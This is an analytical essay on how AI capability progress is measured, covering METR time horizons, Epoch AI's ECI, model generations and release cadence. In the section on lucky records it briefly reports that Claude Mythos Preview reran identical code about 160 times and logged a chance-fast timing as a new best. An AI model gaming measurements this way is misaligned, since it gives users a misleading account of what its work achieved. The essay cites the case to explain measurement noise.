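As a small example, suppose *α* is 1 for every benchmark, so that a model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 percent when it is one unit above and 27 percent when it is one unit below. Suppose also that an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. A model from 2023 scores 73 percent on it, so its ability is 1. A model from 2024 scores 95 percent on it, so its ability is about 3. The 2024 model also scores 27 percent on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 4. A model from 2026 that scores 73 percent on the new benchmark then has an ability of about 5, even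 though nobody ran it on the old one. The 2024 model connects the two benchmarks, and with dozens of benchmarks there are many such connections.

The zero in the example is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference the same, so the equation predicts the same scores. The unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying all the abilities and difficulties by ten and dividing every *α* by ten also leaves the predictions the same. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, purely because Epoch AI changed the scale.

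Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The two gaps are equal on the ECI's scale, but GPT-6 Astra is not "1.2 percent more capable" than Fable 5.1 in any meaningful sense. The single number also hides differences between fields. On mathematics benchmarks alone GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, while on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A forecaster interested in coding agents would rank the two models the other way round from the overall index. By November their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

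METR's curve and the ECI's have almost the same equation. If *C* is the logarithm of an agent's horizon and *D* is the logarithm of a task's human time, the ECI formula becomes METR's, except that METR gives each agent its own slope while the ECI gives one to each benchmark. METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from how the models perform. Steady growth in the ECI, which plots as a straight line, can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in time horizon, which plots as an upward curve. Lewis considers the two graphs essentially one picture with different vertical axes.

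The time horizon is easier to use for forecasting milestones because it is expressed in hours of human work, so a month-long task corresponds to 167 hours. Finding the ECI score that corresponds to a month-long task would require matching the index to task lengths, which again depends on measuring how long tasks take people. But the ECI draws on far more test results, which makes it useful for checking whether a change in METR's trend also appears in other benchmarks.

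### Errors in the human times

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 have estimated times. Measured times are also imprecise. In its March note, METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates come within a factor of four.

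An error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every agent's horizon doubles, and the line on the graph moves up but keeps the same slope. A forecast date moves earlier by only one doubling time.

An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time. Suppose METR is right that GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes but has overestimated the length of the long tasks so much that its figure for Opus 4.5's horizon is twice what it should be. Then there were 5.5 doublings between the two models instead of 6.5, and the doubling time is 179 days instead of 151.

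The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would move a forecast milestone by about five months. The choice of workers can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as its maintainers did.

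The measured horizons have some known biases in both directions. The tasks with the longest listed times probably take less time than listed, because the largest of many noisy estimates tend to be overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' horizons should be about 30 percent lower, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. METR had left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

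ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR's stronger workers did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real trend would be faster than the measured one. Checking this requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR. The small changes in doubling time are reassuring about the errors the reanalysis covered, but they don't make up for the lack of measured times on long tasks.

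### Few tasks and a rigid curve

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the human times. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so a few of them can change a leading model's result substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Most of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work, which is making a program or model perform as well as possible.

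The shape of the logistic curve can also give a better agent a shorter 50% horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical agent's 50% horizon was 9 hours, compared with 12 for the real one, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve allows for very few failures on very easy tasks, so when an agent does fail a few, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

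METR tried about ten alternative curves. Reasonable ones lowered the estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35 percent and raised those of their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. To compare the curves, METR fitted each one with a family of tasks left out and checked how well it predicted the agent's results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted these results best, which suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each agent.

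METR also found a mistake in its software, which until 3 March 2026 included a term that slightly flattened every curve. Removing the term cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons less. This kind of error affects the doubling time because it moves the two ends of the trend line by different amounts.

### Does every doubling represent the same progress?

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, we would not know whether going from 5 minutes to 10 takes as much improvement as going from 5 hours to 10 hours. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight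 line elsewhere. Half-hour tasks are therefore not much harder for an agent than two-minute ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fall in the flat stretch, but growth did not slow once horizons passed 30 minutes, as it should have if those doublings were easier. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days, all beyond the flat stretch. Both horizons have wide error ranges, but they give no sign that the rapid growth after 2023 partly reflects the scale rather than the agents.

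Lewis argues that AI ability has no scale with equal intervals, and that without one it makes no sense to ask whether progress is exponential or slowing down. A thermometer has equal intervals because one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. But a score of 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test suggests more mathematical ability than a score of 4, not 50 percent more.

Equal increases in time horizon need not be equal increases in ability, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress, because the horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is little more than one doubling, after at least twelve since GPT-2. The measurements alone can't establish which description is right.

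Lewis also suggests that the exponential growth may come partly from how task lengths relate to test scores. Measured horizons rise roughly exponentially with an agent's total score on METR's tasks. If 228 tasks were spread evenly over the 17 or so doublings between one second and 30 hours, each doubling would contain about 14 tasks, and an agent would double its horizon by passing 14 more. Steady gains in the number of tasks passed would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

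The objection also applies to the ECI. The gaps between its scores depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the data show only which model is better, not by how much. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current and near-future models, so a change in the kind of tests they write could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

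METR (2026), a January note by a main author of the 2025 paper, responded to earlier criticism before Lewis wrote. It concedes that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. The author could not say whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. It defends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months and the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030. The author argues that because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even sizeable errors in individual times hardly change the slope. The note accepts one exception, raised by METR's Tom Cunningham. If METR has consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

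That is a good answer to worries about noise, but Lewis would have the same complaint about a perfectly precise graph. A better reply is that one can forecast when agents will reach a 167-hour horizon even if the intervals of ability aren't equal, as long as the horizon keeps growing at a regular rate. But Lewis's argument removes one reason to expect that regularity. If doublings are not equal amounts of progress, the two from 40 hours to about 160 could be much harder or easier than the two from 10 hours to 40, and only tests with tasks of that length can show which.

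## Is one model generation a steady unit of progress?

Forecasters often count progress in generations and predict, for example, another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Such a forecast works only if each generation adds about as much ability as the last, or if the size of the next jump can be predicted some other way. The strongest argument that it can be predicted is in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

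### Aschenbrenner's argument

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms can achieve the same result with fewer operations, so Aschenbrenner combines training compute and algorithmic improvements into "effective compute". If a new method matches an old result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute has grown tenfold, even on the same hardware. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which can be added together.

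For raw compute he uses Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Increase over previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 75-fold |
| GPT-4 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 27- to 133-fold |

Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He adds 1 to 2 orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

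He then projects compute and algorithmic efficiency, which had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, to the end of 2027. He expects 2 more orders of magnitude from compute, possibly 3, and 1 to 3 from algorithms. He puts the total at 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he considers it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

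Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year each add up to only 4 orders of magnitude over four years, the period Aschenbrenner names. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027, which brings the total close to 5. The bottom of his range, 3 orders of magnitude, is harder to reconcile with the conclusion because it is well short of the 4.5 he gives as the minimum for GPT-2 to GPT-4.

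The sum leaves out a third source of progress, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Unhobbling lets a model use abilities it already has, for example by having it reason step by step, giving it tools, or training it on human ratings of its answers. He could not put these changes on the same scale, but he thought they contributed a roughly similar amount and expected them to turn chatbots into agents.

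### Which premises have held

The prediction about unhobbling has held up best. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that models could not think before answering, use a computer or work on a problem for a week. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their errors. Three months later, OpenAI previewed o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. By November 2026, the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a workweek.

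He also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no way around the shortage. Neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI shows a stall since then.

Algorithms have probably improved at least as fast as he assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the rate with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. Comparing Llama models that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute gives a *k* of about 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's score with *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute. Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3. The estimate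 is very uncertain, because the three Llama families imply different values of *k*, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

The premise about raw compute is the most doubtful. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have brought frontier training runs to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

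By a rough estimate from the equation, compute accounts for less than half of the lead that the best Claude models of 2026 have over GPT-4. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used at most 12.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, based on the lowest estimate for GPT-4. With a *k* of 0.168, that adds 0.42 units. GPT-5 was already 1.05 units above GPT-4, and the best Claude models of 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.

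The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. A reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes an outside guess of around 10²⁷, which would be close to the long-run trend. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. The largest training runs may therefore have kept to Aschenbrenner's schedule, while other models reached the frontier with far less compute.

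The last premise is that multiplying effective compute by the same factor always brings the same gain in ability. Within each Llama family, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. But Aschenbrenner measures ability by comparing models to students of different ages, which he admits is flawed, and the comparison doesn't make clear what the next jump should look like. He rated GPT-4 as a smart high-school student when its time horizon on software tasks was about five minutes, and most high-school students can work on a problem for longer than that.

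### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

No ordinary benchmark can compare the last two completed jumps before GPT-6. GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU already left little room for improvement. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4.1 scored only about 4 points higher, and that a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

Epoch AI dealt with this by choosing different benchmarks for each jump. It picked tests that researchers cited widely at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, and found dramatic improvements both times. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4, but weaker evidence that the two jumps were equally large, because a test that the earlier model did badly on always leaves room for a big gain. For three of the tests, Epoch AI also had to use later versions of GPT-4 instead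 of the original, which probably made the second jump look smaller than it was.

METR's time horizon covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by this measure the two generations of progress look very similar. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in 1,020 days and 4.6 in 877 days, or one doubling every 197 days and then one every 189.

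The resemblance depends on the task set. METR's January 2026 revision lowered the original GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. The table uses the revised figures for those two models and the old figure for GPT-3.

| | Days between releases | Growth on original tasks | Growth on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,020 | 36-fold | 23-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 25-fold | 60-fold |

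On the original tasks the first jump is larger, and on the revised tasks the second is larger by far.

The next generation brought a smaller gain but arrived much sooner. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a 40-hour workweek, it is about 11 times GPT-5's horizon of roughly three and a half hours, compared with a 60-fold gain in the previous generation. That is 3.5 doublings in 392 days, or one every 112 days, compared with one every 149 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the revised tasks. The workweek figure is approximate and comes from a newer task set, but if it is roughly right, measuring growth per generation would show progress slowing even though the horizon was doubling faster.

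### Why GPT-5 seemed like a small step

GPT-5 disappointed many experienced users. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model an incremental improvement, but also said it matched past trends almost exactly. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

Most of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached users through other models. The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how it built up, with the reasoning models at their high settings:

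| Model | Estimated ability | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.17 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, but only 0.14 of that was new to someone who had been using o3. People who had stayed with GPT-4o could gain up to 0.88 if they used GPT-5's slower reasoning mode. Wildeford thought that the free version of ChatGPT, which about 98 percent of users had, did not offer extended reasoning, so many users may not have seen the full improvement.

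The size of this generation also depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. Wildeford reports a rumour that the company had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 or o3, and argues that o1 deserved it most. If GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, had been given the name, the step from GPT-4 would have been 0.49 units. It would have been 0.68 with o1 or 0.91 with o3, even though the models themselves were the same.

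### Converting generations into years

Ability gained per year avoids the naming problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore represents

1.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1.9 years of average progress,

or between 1.6 and 2.3 years across the confidence interval. In fact the two releases were 2.4 years apart. GPT-5's 0.14-unit gain over o3 represents about three months of progress, and it came out a little less than four months after o3.

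The 0.56-unit gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is a convenient yardstick for a year's average progress, but the two models came out only 161 days apart. The gap was large partly because GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had released earlier. GPT-5 scored 0.36 units higher than o3-mini, the better of those two, which is about eight months of average progress.

A forecast in units of ability can sound different depending on which past gain it is compared with. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projects a rise of about 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028, which it describes both as three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and as twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

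The yearly rate may not be steady either. When the same analysis allowed the trend to change once, the best fit showed the frontier rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take three years at the earlier rate and a year and a half at the later one. The evidence for the change is suggestive at best, since the method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulations that had none. More recently, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Converting generations to years therefore requires specifying which years the rate comes from.

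### Why version numbers stopped tracking compute

OpenAI's early version numbers roughly indicated how much compute a model had used. Wildeford describes an implicit pattern in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each had about ten times the effective compute of the one before. Under this pattern, a whole version number meant about a hundredfold increase, and GPT-5 should have had ten times the effective compute of GPT-4.5.

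It almost certainly did not. Wildeford estimated that OpenAI would not have enough hardware for such a model until the end of 2025, several months after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 also responded so quickly that he thought OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. If he was right, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. This is an inference from speed and hardware, since OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

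GPT-5 could still be much better because developers had found other ways to improve models. Wildeford lists reinforcement learning after the main training, more computation while the model works on an answer, and better scaffolds. *The case for AGI by 2030* counts reinforcement learning and longer thinking as separate drivers of progress, alongside larger base models.

Kaplan's data show how much these other methods can add when pretraining barely improves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. (Claude 3.6 is the informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet.) On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the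 gain from 3.5 to 3.7 was 0.41 units, or about nine months of average frontier progress.

OpenAI's models show the same split. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. Radar Digital notes that the test setups differed between models, so a gap of a few points means little. But the 12-point gap here is larger than the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

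Even a single model can score very differently depending on its training and tools. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4's base model solved 5 percent of an early set of METR's agent tasks. The version that OpenAI released solved 20 percent, and GPT-4 reached nearly 40 percent with better training after release, better tools and a better scaffold. A claim about what "the GPT-4 generation" could do as an agent might refer to any of these figures.

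Large advances can also arrive without a new main version number. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Claude Mythos Preview made more than eight months' worth of progress in about two months, but Anthropic gave it a new name and no new generation number. A count of main version numbers would leave out that advance and include GPT-5 as a full generation, even though GPT-5's gain over o3 was worth about three months of progress.

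### Are agents at their "GPT-3 stage"?

A claim that agents are at their GPT-3 stage suggests that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 comes next. To test it, a forecaster would need to choose a measure and a starting level, then predict how much agents will improve and by what date.

Suppose we measure progress by METR's time horizon and start from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026. We can then make a testable prediction. If agents repeat the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as METR first measured it, their horizon will grow 36-fold in 1,020 days, to 1,440 hours by June 2029.

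However, it would not confirm the comparison with GPT-3. Someone who thinks agents are already at their GPT-4 stage would expect the horizon to grow 25-fold in 877 days, to 1,000 hours by January 2029. Under the GPT-3 claim, it would be about 870 hours in the same month. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish 870 hours from 1,000. Both claims amount to METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days. Someone who expects the recent doubling time of 3.6 months to continue would disagree with both, because that pace would bring a 1,000-hour horizon about a year earlier, in January 2028.

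The claim might instead be about usefulness. Aschenbrenner describes GPT-3 as commercially useful in a few narrow ways, such as writing short marketing copy, and GPT-4 as something he used every day. A testable version for agents would name a job, such as maintaining a company's billing software, and give the share of the work that customers accept without corrections today and the share expected by a certain date.

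The answer would also depend on the type of task. METR reported in January 2026 that agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times longer for software than for using a computer by sight. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, compared with 5.2 for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By this measure, the same agents were at least one generation further along in software than in using a computer by sight.

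## Does releasing more often make progress look faster?

Measuring ability gained per year avoids relying on how developers name model generations, but a change in how often they release models can still distort the measurement. By Segreto's count, the average gap between flagship releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. More frequent releases can make the same underlying progress look faster because they keep the best public model closer to what developers have in the lab and give more models a chance to set a record score by luck.

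### Fresher models

Suppose a developer's internal ability rises by one point a month, or 12 a year, and each release includes everything achieved so far. With one release a year, the best public model is six months old on average, and so six points behind. With monthly releases, it is half a month old and half a point behind. Suppose the developer switches from yearly to monthly releases at the start of the third year:

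| Year | Releases | Average internal ability | Average best public score | Gain on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 106 | 100 | |
| 2 | 1 | 118 | 112 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 130 | 129.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 142 | 141.5 | 12 |

The switch to more frequent releases adds 5.5 points to the public series once, and then growth returns to 12 points a year. A forecaster who took 17.5 points a year as the new pace would expect a milestone 36 points away in about two years instead of three.

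This distortion affects only series that carry the best score forward, such as a chart of the best model available on each day. If the forecaster plots each model at its own release date, the points in this example all lie on the developer's true line. Periods with more releases still contribute more points and so have more influence on the fitted line, but this is a milder problem.

When gaps are uneven, the best model is on average older than half the average gap, because a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For gaps *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, the average age is

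(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …) / 2(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …).

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1-mini in September 2024, there were five gaps between ECI records, averaging 110 days. Because one gap lasted 352 days, the record-holder at any given time had been out for 123 days on average. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the gaps averaged 53 days and the record-holder had been out for 32 days on average. If scores rise 12 points a year, a record-holder that is 91 days newer scores about 3 points higher.

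A daily chart can be misleading, as it was in the summer of 2026. Fable 5's record of about 162 stood for twelve weeks, until Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 166 in early September. The chart shows progress stopping and then jumping, although the developers were presumably improving their models throughout.

### Luckier records

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so part of it is luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse to language models. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the top model on a leaderboard is likely to be lucky as well as good, so its score tends to exceed its true ability. The problem gets worse as more models compete and the differences between them shrink.

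Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes an unusually clear case of repeated measurement producing a record without any improvement to the program. A user had asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code in the hope of a favourable measurement. The program typically took about 7.58 microseconds. One run took 7.473, which was 1.4 percent less, and the model noted it as a new best.

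The ECI's 90 percent ranges for leading models extend about 3 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If several models have the same true ability, the highest of their scores will overstate it by an average of 1.0 point with two models, 2.1 with five and 2.8 with ten. A constant overstatement doesn't change the slope of a trend, so this effect makes progress look faster only when the number of contenders grows. Going from two equal contenders to ten would give a one-time increase of roughly 1.8 points in the top score. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the uncertainty affects all models alike and can't change their order.

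Some ECI records are probably due to luck. Of the twelve records after o1-mini's, three beat the previous one by less than a point, including Fable 5's, which beat GPT-5.5 Pro's by 0.8. Later data can also change which model holds a record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, by 153.3 to 153.1.

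### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examines whether progress has really sped up once cadence is taken into account. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code

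Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

| Preparation | What goes into the fit |
|---|---|
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones, at its release date |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far on each day |
| Daily interpolated | A value for each day on a straight line between one record and the next |

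The daily interpolated version is meant to remove the effect of cadence. It interpolates the score as a model ages rather than holding it flat, and it gives every day the same weight regardless of how many models came out around it. Using named releases gives some protection against lucky records, because models are selected by name rather than score.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version. The first three were a single straight line, a pair of lines with one for reasoning models and another for the rest, and a line that could bend once. The other five steepen smoothly: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because the METR data are already logarithms, an exponential fit to them means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

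A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by backtesting, which means fitting them to earlier data and testing their predictions against later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors on all later data. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also left out each model and each stretch of days in turn to check whether the choice of best curve depended on any one of them.

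The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of a speed-up. These conclusions held in all four preparations of the data, so release frequency alone can't explain the acceleration.

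The winning curve, which has a separate line for reasoning models, benefited from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn that line in mid-2024, because no reasoning models had come out. The backtest shows that the split describes the period well, but not that a forecaster would have seen the change coming. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is a label for several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation while a model works on its answer. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

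### Fourteen points a year

In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The first estimate is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Fable 5, and the second on ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

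The two distortions are too small to explain the difference between the slopes, which adds up to about 14 points over the 21 months from o1-mini to Fable 5. Luckier records could contribute perhaps 2 points. Fresher models could contribute about 3, but that effect doesn't apply here because Epoch AI plotted each record at its release date.

The trend line has also been tested once, on GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI took its data two days before the model came out, and the trend implied a score of 165.3 for its release day, with a 90 percent range from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports that the model scored 166. That score comes from a later fit of the index, which also raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 161.1 to 162, so GPT-6 Astra might have been closer to 165 on the September scale. Either score is close to the trend's estimate, but the test is weak. The range is nearly 9 points wide, or more than seven months of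 progress, so the score would probably have fallen inside it even if the trend were somewhat wrong.

### Why one growth curve can't be fixed

Although the separate lines did best overall, Epoch AI found that several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on any given measure, and it declined to name a precise growth rate. The curves stay close together over the period with data and for the next six months, which is as far ahead as the main test went, but they diverge after that. In mid-2027, the ECI's slope will still be 14 points a year if it jumped once from 6 to 14, but about 25 if it rose steadily from 6 in early 2024 to 14 in mid-2025 and keeps rising at the same rate.

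The record ECI scores since o1-mini fit a single jump in the slope better than a steadily rising slope. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. If the slope had been rising steadily, the second rate would have been about 5 points a year higher than the first. This evidence isn't decisive, because a 3-point error in Fable 5's score would change the second rate by 3.6 points a year.

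### Is the speed-up confined to tasks with automatic checking?

Reinforcement learning depends on telling good results from bad ones many thousands of times. A computer can run a program's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the right one, but it can't judge as easily whether a business plan is sensible. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and results are easy to check. It adds that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

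The ECI is the broadest of the three. Epoch AI fits it to 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, games and factual questions as well as mathematics and code. But a benchmark that is run on hundreds of models has to be cheap to score, so even a broad index will contain few tasks that only an expert can judge.

WeirdML V2 complicates this explanation, because progress on it didn't speed up even though a computer scores it too, by how accurately the submitted code classifies data. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on working that way. If so, automatic checking allows a speed-up only when the task also resembles what developers train on. Alternatively, the test may have missed a real change, since WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

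Progress on WeirdML appears to have been fast, even though it didn't speed up. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, language models estimated how long the tasks would take a human researcher. By these estimates, the time horizon of the best models grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling steadily about every 4.8 months. That is close to METR's doubling time for models since 2023. Because language models guessed the human times, the steadiness of the trend is more informative than the horizon lengths themselves.

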